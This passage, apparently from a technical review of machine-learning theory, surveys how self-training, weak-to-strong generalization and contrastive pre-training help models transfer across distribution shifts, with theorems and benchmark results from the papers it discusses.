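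About 20% of the starting images had a misclassified neighbor close enough that the two still looked very similar. The misclassified set makes up only 6.3% of the distribution, so its neighborhood is about 3.2 times as large. Taken at face value, this factor implies an error bound of about 5.7% plus the separation term. Self-training on 10,000 new images per class, with a consistency penalty, reduced the error to 4.3%.

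The new classifier was also right on 67% of the misclassified neighbors that the search found (excluding those almost identical to their starting image). It corrected them more often when they were closer to the starting image. None of these images were in the training data, so these corrections are fairly direct evidence for the mechanism in the proof.

A second set of experiments added the parts of the objective one at a time, on six pairs of image data sets that were then standard. Four pairs involve digits, one involves traffic signs and one involves everyday objects.

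| Target accuracy (%) | Source model | Pseudolabels only | + consistency | + hidden layers | + ignoring some pseudolabels | No pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 20.6 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 83.2 |
| SynDigits → SVHN | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
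| SynSigns → GTSRB | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 42.8 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.6 |

The consistency penalty is *virtual adversarial training*, which looks for the small change to an image that most alters the prediction, then penalizes that difference in prediction. In the next column, training also applies such changes to the network's hidden layers. In the column after that, the network may ignore the pseudolabels it fits worst, and training pushes it to make its own confident predictions on those images. In the last column, source labels and confident predictions on the target replace the pseudolabels.

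Every added part improved accuracy on every pair. Most figures come from a single run, though, and they are the best accuracy reached during training, measured on target images whose labels wouldn't be available in practice.

### How realistic the conditions are

The theorem requires the first model to label more than two thirds of every target class correctly, which it may not do after a large shift. For example, the source model for the rotated digits got 32% right on the target. Three of the six pairs above also fail this condition, because their average accuracy is below two thirds and so at least one class must be as well. Self-training still gained 8 to 37 points on those three, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

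An appendix to the paper has a weaker version, in which only sets of wrongly pseudolabeled examples have to expand. Each such set above a certain size must have correctly pseudolabeled neighbors that outweigh it. Applied to the set of all mistakes, this condition requires more than half of the pseudolabels to be correct, and MNIST → SVHN does not meet even this requirement.

Expansion is also hard to check on real data, because it concerns every small subset of a distribution that nobody can observe in full. The BigGAN test measured the neighborhood of only one set, the classifier's mistakes. Generated images are probably better connected than photographs, since the generator turns similar random numbers into similar pictures.

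Finally, the theorem describes the best solution of the objective, which training may not find. The objective counts errors and inconsistencies, which gradient descent can't minimize directly, so the experiments use smoother substitutes. *How Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training* (Zhang et al., 2022) proves that repeated self-training converges for networks with one hidden layer, with an improvement of order $1/\sqrt M$ from $M$ unlabeled examples. But *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives hard cases in which ordinary self-training fails and a modified version recovers the true target labels.

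### Unlearning a misleading feature

In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), Chen, Wei and colleagues analyze the training process for linear classifiers under one kind of shift. A *spurious* feature predicts the label in the source but not in the target. In one of their experiments, hair color perfectly predicted gender in the labeled celebrity photos but was unrelated to it in the unlabeled ones.

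Let $x_1$ be the features that really determine the label and $x_2$ the spurious ones, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Starting from the source classifier, one takes gradient steps to reduce

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\exp(-|w_1^\top x_1+w_2^\top x_2|)\big],$$

and rescales $w$ to length 1 after each step. This is equivalent to self-training with new pseudolabels at every step. The loss is low when predictions are confident, and nothing in it refers to spurious features.

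Still, it can remove them. In the target, the spurious part of the score is just random noise. Suppose the real features give an example a score of 2 and the noise adds or subtracts 1. The average loss is then $(e^{-1}+e^{-3})/2\approx0.21$, while without the noise it is $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. For confident examples, therefore, a smaller $w_2$ lowers the loss. Near the decision boundary the effect reverses. At a score of 0, the loss is 1 without noise and 0.37 with it, so these examples push $w_2$ up. The outcome depends on which examples dominate, and Chen and colleagues assume the following:

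- In the target, $x_2$ is Gaussian with mean zero and independent of both $x_1$ and the label.
- The real features form a mixture of well-separated groups, each with a single smooth peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The source classifier has a low loss on the target, $w_1$ has length at least 1/2, and the spurious part adds little variance to its score.

Gradient descent then shrinks the length of $w_2$ below any $\varepsilon$ in about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, given on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ unlabeled examples. This result allows the source and target to be far apart and does not rely on neighborhoods.

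In experiments with neural networks, self-training raised target accuracy on the celebrity photos from 81% to 88%. On handwritten digits whose color matched the label 95% of the time in the source, it raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the color matched 97% of the time, self-training lowered target accuracy from the source model's 72% to 67%. So a fairly small increase in the source model's reliance on color was enough to make self-training harmful.

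In a two-class version of the digit task, Chen and colleagues also checked whether individual predictions changed as the theory predicts. For 93% of test images, the average score over different colors kept its sign and moved away from zero, while the variation due to color fell.

### Strong models that learn from weaker ones

In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a newer form of the same puzzle, a strong pre-trained model learns from a weaker model's labels and often outperforms it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup in 2023 as an analogy for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

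Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the improvement with expansion. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate within a class and $e$ the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. For a student whose predictions are fully consistent between neighbors, the error is at most

$$e+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right).$$

Here $c$ has a new meaning. It compares a set's share of the correctly labeled examples with its neighbors' share of the wrongly labeled ones. If the student disagrees with the teacher about as often as the teacher is wrong, the bound guarantees an improvement only when $c$ exceeds 2/3.

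Their analysis removes two limitations of the earlier theorem. The student's prediction only has to stay the same on most neighbors of most examples, whereas Wei and colleagues count an input as inconsistent if a single altered version changes the prediction. The teacher may also leave examples unlabeled, while adapting the earlier theorem directly would require it to label at least two thirds of the data.

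Lang and colleagues also make expansion easier to test. Checking exactly whether every subset expands is coNP-complete, and so infeasible for large data sets. But only sets of right or wrong answers that the student could produce need to expand, and one can estimate their expansion from a finite sample. Finding the worst such set is still intractable, so they searched for it by retraining the student on many random samples.

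They ran this test on movie reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the two occurred equally often. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pre-trained language model. Neighbors were paraphrases generated by other language models.

| Reviews with a label from the rule | Measured $c$ | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
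|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. The theory correctly separates the class where the student improved on the rule from the one where it didn't. On reviews that the rule left unlabeled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive, below the bounds of 37% and 33%. This is a small test, and the true worst-case expansion could be lower than the search found. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the pseudolabel bound to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The observed error was 17%, lower than both the 32% bound and the error of the labels used for training.

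These tests involve no shift between the teacher's training data and the student's. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) added a shift in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a much stronger pre-trained network. On ImageNet without a shift, training the student on the teacher's labels closed about 61% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels. When the images the teacher labeled came from new camera locations, hospitals or time periods, it closed only 1.8% of the gap on average, and on satellite images from a different period the student was slightly worse than its teacher. The student was also worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

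The student's improvement depends on more than the teacher's accuracy. AlexNet, the teacher, correctly labeled 55% of the ImageNet images and 67% of the tissue images from a new hospital, yet the student closed 61% of the gap on ImageNet and 3% on the tissue images. This is probably because a shift makes the teacher's mistakes systematic. If the teacher mislabels a whole region of similar images, few of them have correctly labeled neighbors. Students did better on text classification, closing 11% to 50% of the gap on product reviews under distribution shift.

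Jeon and colleagues improved the image results by using several teachers and learning how much weight to give each one during training. With three teachers, the average share of the gap closed rose from 1.8% to 16%.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a model in which hidden "concepts" generate the data, the proportions of these concepts change between source and target, and the weak labels are also biased. They prove that training on the weak labels, or having the strong model revise them first, fails to converge to the right answer however much data is available. An idealized procedure that infers the hidden proportions from the weak labels does converge, but it may not be practical. These results are compatible with the expansion theorems, whose bounds also allow some error even with infinite data.

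Another approach is to try to discard the wrong labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. They train this filter on a labeled benchmark, apply it to unlabeled questions from other benchmarks, and keep only the answers it rates most likely to be correct. In one test, the teacher was a language model with 1 billion parameters and the student had 13 billion. The student's accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen teacher labels, 80.9% with filtered labels and 81.2% with true labels. Filtered labels gave significantly worse results than true labels in only two of eight such teacher-student pairs. The filter became less reliable when the task changed format, for instance from multiple-choice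 questions to chess puzzles.

### When more rounds do harm

If one round of self-training removes errors, it's natural to try more rounds. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyze repeated self-training in linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from the previous one's predictions on a fresh batch of inputs.

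With fewer examples than features, a batch covers only some of the directions in which inputs can vary, and the new model loses whatever the old one had learned about the rest. Noise is spread over all directions, so it fades quickly. The true signal survives longer if it lies in a direction where the inputs vary a lot. Suppose the inputs have variance $s$ in the signal's direction and 1 in all others. Let $r$ be the length of the true coefficient vector and $\tau=p/n-1$, for $p$ features and $n$ examples per batch. After $t$ rounds, the error from forgetting the signal is

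$$B_t=r^2s\left(1-\Big(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\Big)^{t+1}\right)^2,$$

which grows with every round. The error from noise shrinks by a factor of about $1+\tau$ per round, apart from a small amount that each new batch adds. The total error is the sum of the two.

For example, with $s=25$, $r=1$, twice as many features as examples, and label noise with variance 4, the formulas give a total error of 4.07 at the start, 1.09 after three rounds, and 3.11 after ten. By the tenth round, almost all of the noise is gone, and nearly all the error comes from forgetting.

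Wu and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve when they trained a deep network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, with a moderate amount of label noise. With more noise, further rounds helped for longer. For the linear case, they also show how to estimate the best stopping point from the original noisy data, without a separate validation set. But the analysis assumes that the initial label errors are random and unrelated to the inputs, and a source model's mistakes after a distribution shift usually aren't.

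## Pre-training on unlabeled data from both domains

Self-training can fail when a shift makes too many of the first pseudolabels wrong. Pre-training avoids this problem at first because it learns features before any classifier exists. Those features must then allow a classifier trained on source labels to work on the target domain.

### Auxiliary information as input or output

*In-N-Out*, by Xie, Kumar and colleagues, tests auxiliary information both as an extra input and as a target that the model learns to predict only during pre-training. One task is to identify a location's land cover, such as grassland, from a series of satellite measurements. Labels exist outside Africa, but the model has to work in Africa. The auxiliary information is climate records, which are available everywhere.

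The theory compares these options in a linear model. The input $x$ determines a short list of features $w=B^\star x$, while $u$ stands for hidden influences that are independent of $x$. Both the label $y$ and the auxiliary information $z$ depend on $w$ and $u$:

$$y=\theta_w^\top w+\theta_u^\top u+\epsilon,\qquad z=A^\star w+C^\star u,$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The distributions of $x$ and $u$ may change between domains, but the equations stay the same.

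Using $z$ as an input helps in the source because $u$ can be recovered from $x$ and $z$ together, but not from $x$ alone. But the model estimates the weight on $z$ from a limited number of labels, so the weight is slightly off. An error of 0.1 in the weight adds about 0.01 to the squared error if $z$ typically has size 1, but about 1 if $z$ is typically ten times as large in the target. For some problems, no matter how many source labels there are, there is a target distribution on which including $z$ increases the error.

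Pre-training a model to predict $z$ from $x$ instead recovers the features $w$ (up to a linear transformation), because $u$ is independent of $x$ and so the part of $z$ that $x$ can predict depends only on $w$. This leaves fewer weights to estimate from the labeled data. With 100 inputs, 5 features and no shift, the expected error from estimating the weights falls by a factor of 20. The first theorem shows that even under distribution shift, for any target distribution the setup allows, the expected error after pre-training is at most that of a model trained on $x$ alone.

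The In-N-Out algorithm combines both uses:

1. Train a model on the labeled source data with $z$ as an extra input.
2. Pre-train a second model to predict $z$ from $x$, using unlabeled data from both domains.
3. Fine-tune the second model on the labeled source data and on unlabeled source inputs, with pseudolabels from the first model.

The final model makes predictions without $z$. The first model labels only source inputs, where $z$ is reliable, and its pseudolabels account for $u$, which acts as noise for a model given only $x$. According to the second theorem, the avoidable target error is, with high probability, at most $\sigma^2/(a-b\sigma^2)$ times the avoidable error of pre-training alone, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the problem. The ratio goes to zero as the label noise does.

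| Target accuracy (%), with 90% intervals | Land cover | Cropland | Celebrity photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary information | 58.3 ± 1.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 72.6 ± 1.4 |
| As input | 54.8 ± 2.0 | 84.2 ± 4.2 | 77.4 ± 1.3 |
| As output | 61.0 ± 1.0 | 91.6 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.6 |
| In-N-Out | 61.5 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 0.6 | 79.4 ± 0.7 |

On both satellite tasks, the extra input lowered target accuracy and pre-training raised it. The target accuracy intervals for pre-training alone and In-N-Out overlap, so it is unclear whether In-N-Out's last step helps on the target. That step helped more on the source, where land cover accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

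The celebrity photos are an exception to the pattern. The task is to predict gender, the target photos show people in hats, and the auxiliary information is a set of attributes such as makeup or a beard. These attributes probably remain reliable when someone wears a hat, and using them as an input helped in both domains. In the cropland task, the location coordinates caused the harm. With vegetation data as the only extra input, target accuracy was 1.5 points above the baseline. So whether an extra input is safe depends on the input, and the theory, which covers only linear models, gives no way to tell in advance.

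### Contrastive pre-training with four images

Contrastive pre-training uses augmentation instead of auxiliary information. To explain how it can transfer between domains, Shen and colleagues give an example with four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels.

Augmentation can blur the distinctions between domains and between classes. Removing color makes a photo look more like a sketch, and a very small crop can make it hard to tell what the picture shows. Suppose augmentation keeps both the domain and the class the same with probability 0.4, changes only the domain with probability 0.3, changes only the class with probability 0.2, and changes both with probability 0.1.

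Training pulls together two augmentations of the same original. If one of them looks like a clock sketch, the other looks like a clock sketch 30% of the time, a clock photo 28%, a butterfly sketch 22% and a butterfly photo 20%. For the loss in the theory, the best features are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these pair probabilities, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvectors are simple patterns of signs:

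| Direction | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Relative eigenvalue | With 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1 | 1 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.16 | 0 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0 | 0.04 |

The value for the class direction is $(0.4+0.3-0.2-0.1)^2=0.16$, the squared difference between the probability that a change keeps the class and the probability that it doesn't. The calculation works the same way for the domain and mixed directions.

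An encoder with three features keeps the constant, domain and class directions. The two sketches differ only in the class feature, so a maximum-margin classifier trained on them uses only that feature and classifies both photos correctly. The domain feature still separates sketches from photos perfectly, but it does no harm because the classifier gives it no weight.

In the last column, augmentation changes only the domain with probability 0.1, only the class with probability 0.3, and both with probability 0.2. A clock sketch therefore turns into a butterfly photo more often than into a clock photo. The encoder loses the class direction and keeps the mixed one, on which each photo has the opposite sign from the sketch of the same class. A classifier that gets both sketches right on this direction gets both photos wrong.

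### The general theorem

*Connectivity* is how likely augmentation is to make examples from two given groups look alike, where a group is one class within one domain. Let $\rho$ be the connectivity within a group, $\alpha$ between groups that differ only in domain, $\beta$ between groups that differ only in class, and $\gamma$ between groups that differ in both. The theorem requires

$$\rho>\max\{\alpha,\beta\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\{\alpha,\beta\}>\gamma .$$

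It also assumes a *stochastic block model*, in which any two examples are connected at random, independently of all other pairs, with a probability that depends only on their groups. Take $r$ classes, $n$ examples per group and $r+1$ features. If $n$ is large enough, a linear classifier trained on the source satisfies, with probability at least 0.999,

$$\text{target error}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta^4(\min\{\alpha,\beta\}-\gamma)^2\,n}\right)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(r),$$

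where $\eta$ is the strength of the classifier's regularization.

Shen and colleagues also prove that another linear classifier on the same features can tell the domains apart, with an error that goes to zero as $n$ grows. The divergence bound of Ben-David and colleagues would therefore guarantee nothing for these features, even though the target error is small.

The block model is much more regular than real data. Photos of two similar clocks are surely more likely to be connected than photos of a wristwatch and a church clock, but the model treats all pairs of clock photos alike.

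### Tests on image benchmarks

In 2022, Shen and colleagues compared contrastive pre-training with DANN and with SENTRY, a self-training method. They tested DANN and SENTRY with their usual augmentations and, separately, with the stronger ones used in pre-training. The table shows the better result for each method.

| Target accuracy (%) | Source labels only | SENTRY | DANN | Contrastive pre-training |
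|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (average of 12 pairs) | 37.7 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

Contrastive pre-training was best or nearly best on all four, although its objective does not refer to domains. Its large lead in the last row is partly due to which methods it was compared with, since an older adaptation method had already reached 75.3% there.

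The contrastive features were not domain-invariant. On DomainNet, which includes photos and sketches of the same kinds of objects, a classifier using these features could tell two domains apart with about 8% error, compared with 14% using DANN's features. The error in telling two classes apart using the contrastive features was similar, at 7%.

Shen and colleagues estimated connectivity by training classifiers to separate augmented images from two groups. They used the classifiers' error rates as the estimates, since a classifier makes more errors when the groups look more alike. On Living-17, the estimates were 37% for $\alpha$, 21% for $\beta$ and 20% for $\gamma$. On DomainNet, they were 27%, 33% and 25%. Both sets satisfy $\min\{\alpha,\beta\}>\gamma$, but only narrowly, and the classifiers had little training data, which probably inflated all the numbers. With a pre-trained model as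 the classifier, the DomainNet estimates were 4.6%, 1.4% and 0.5%, which separates $\gamma$ much more clearly from $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

They then fitted the formula

$$\text{target accuracy}\approx(\alpha/\gamma)^{w_1}(\beta/\gamma)^{w_2}$$

to the 12 DomainNet pairs, after adjusting for how hard each target was. It explained 78% of the variation ($R^2=0.78$), compared with an average of 21% for the competing methods. That is a strong fit, but it uses two fitted parameters on only 12 points. The fitted $w_1$ was also 14.9, so a 5% higher $\alpha/\gamma$ about doubles the predicted value, and small errors in the estimates matter a lot.

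Another experiment changed the connectivity directly, and it is better evidence for the theory than the fit. On Living-17, Shen and colleagues pre-trained only on the images that were easiest for a domain classifier to assign to a domain, which removed the images that bridge the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. Keeping the hardest images did not cause the same loss, so the effect isn't simply due to selecting images by difficulty.

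### Weaker assumptions and a better classifier

The condition $\beta>\gamma$ may not be necessary. If the encoder in the four-image example keeps all four features, the classifier's score for the clock photo is proportional to the class eigenvalue minus the mixed eigenvalue. This difference is $2(\alpha-\gamma)$, which does not depend on $\beta$.

In the follow-up *Beyond Separability* (2022), HaoChen, Wei, Ma and colleagues prove a general result of this kind without the block model. The result mainly requires every target example to be several times more strongly connected to source examples of its own class than to those of any other class (a factor of 8 is enough). The links between domains can be weak, but not too weak compared with the links between groups in general.

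The proof uses a different classifier on top of the features. Let $f(x)$ be the features of an input, $b_i$ the average features of source class $i$, and $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x)^\top]$ over the unlabeled data. The predicted class is

$$\arg\max_i\ f(x)^\top\Sigma^{t-1}b_i .$$

With $t=1$, this compares an input with each class average. If the features capture the connections perfectly, the score is the total connection between the input and source class $i$. With too few features, the scores become noisy. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ gives more weight to the directions in which the features vary most, which are less noisy. The result approximates a random walk of $t$ steps along the connections. A walk that starts at a clock photo is more likely to end at a clock sketch than at a butterfly sketch. If the walk is too long, where it ends no longer depends on where it started.

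On Living-17, an ordinary linear classifier trained on the source had 54.7% accuracy on the target, and the new classifier with $t=2$ had 72.0%. On Entity-30, the accuracies were 46.4% and 65.1%. Both classifiers used the same pre-trained features in each comparison, so the features contained much information about the target that ordinary training on source labels did not use.

### Adding self-training

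Self-training on the target can also correct the classifier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested this on eight data sets in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*. Average target accuracy was 48.9% with source labels only, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with contrastive pre-training and 67.6% with contrastive pre-training followed by self-training. The combination beat the better single method by 3 to 8 points on seven data sets and by 1.8 on the eighth. Without a distribution shift, adding self-training to contrastive pre-training raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

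To find out why, Garg and colleagues froze the features and trained linear classifiers on them, some with source labels and some with target labels. Contrastive pre-training improved the features, since classifiers trained with target labels were about 14 points more accurate on contrastive features than on features learned without it. Classifiers trained with source labels did considerably worse than those trained with target labels. Self-training mainly narrowed this gap, by improving how the classifier uses the features.

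They explain this with a model that has both reliable and spurious features. Contrastive pre-training weakens the spurious features relative to the reliable ones but doesn't eliminate them, so a classifier trained on source labels still uses them. As in the work of Chen and colleagues, self-training can remove that reliance if the initial pseudolabels are accurate enough. In some cases they are accurate enough only with pre-training, and both methods are needed to succeed.

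Garg and colleagues also challenge the connectivity theory, arguing that its assumptions may not hold when augmentation fails to hide the spurious features. The gap they measured shows that transfer from source to target is imperfect in practice.

### Results on realistic shifts

Sketches and photos differ in an unusually tidy way. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested methods for unlabeled data on eight data sets with shifts that occur in actual use. The authors include Xie, Shen, Kumar and Liang from the Stanford papers, so this was not an outside check, but the results were mostly negative. Four of the data sets involve classifying or rating images with the usual augmentations:

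| Result on the target | Tumors, new hospital (accuracy, %) | Land use, later years (worst region, %) | Animals, new cameras (F1 score) | Wealth, new countries (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 0.49 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 0.33 |
| Noisy Student (self-training) | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 0.42 |
| SwAV (contrastive) | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 0.45 |

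Contrastive pre-training helped a lot with tumors and a little with land use. On land use, a model trained with true labels for the unlabeled images reached 58.7%, and the best method closed only about an eighth of the gap to that model. On the other four data sets, which cover wheat detection, molecules, online comments and product reviews, no method clearly beat training on source labels alone.

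Augmentation explains some of the failures. Cropping a picture of a wheat field can remove the wheat heads that the model is supposed to find. Augmentations for text and molecules were less developed than those for images, so Sagawa and colleagues used none on those data sets and didn't run SwAV on them. The animal photos test adaptation less directly, because the unlabeled images came from cameras other than the target ones. The wealth data did include unlabeled target images, and pre-training still didn't help.

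### Changing the connections

If missing connections cause such failures, better-chosen augmentations should help. *Connect Later* (2024) notes that generic augmentations can connect the wrong groups, while the resulting features still separate the classes within each domain. Its method therefore keeps generic augmentations for pre-training and, during fine-tuning, adds augmentations designed for the particular shift. For the animal photos, it pastes animals onto backgrounds from other habitats.

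The thesis *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), which includes this work, gives a two-class example in which pre-training and targeted augmentation are both necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning after pre-training has a high target error because the connections are misaligned. Targeted augmentation without pre-training also fails because it can't reach some target inputs from any labeled input. Using both brings the target error to zero.

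Connectivity has also influenced work on *domain generalization*, where even unlabeled target data are unavailable during training. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding an ordinary contrastive loss lowered average accuracy from 70.6% to 68.9% on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles. When they used stronger augmentation and pulled together images of the same class from different source domains, accuracy rose to 71.8%. Their full method, which also keeps the features close to those of a pre-trained model, reached 73.5%. It still reached 73.1% without the cross-domain pairs and stronger augmentation, so most of the gain came from the pre-trained model.

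Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, show that the trade-off between expansion and separation also applies to contrastive learning, though their theory doesn't include domain shift. They also developed a measure of how much augmented images overlap, which needs no labels and tracks later accuracy well. A similar measure would be useful for domain adaptation, because estimating $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ requires the classes of target images. But measuring overlap alone wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't show whether a clock photo is connected to clock sketches or to butterfly sketches.
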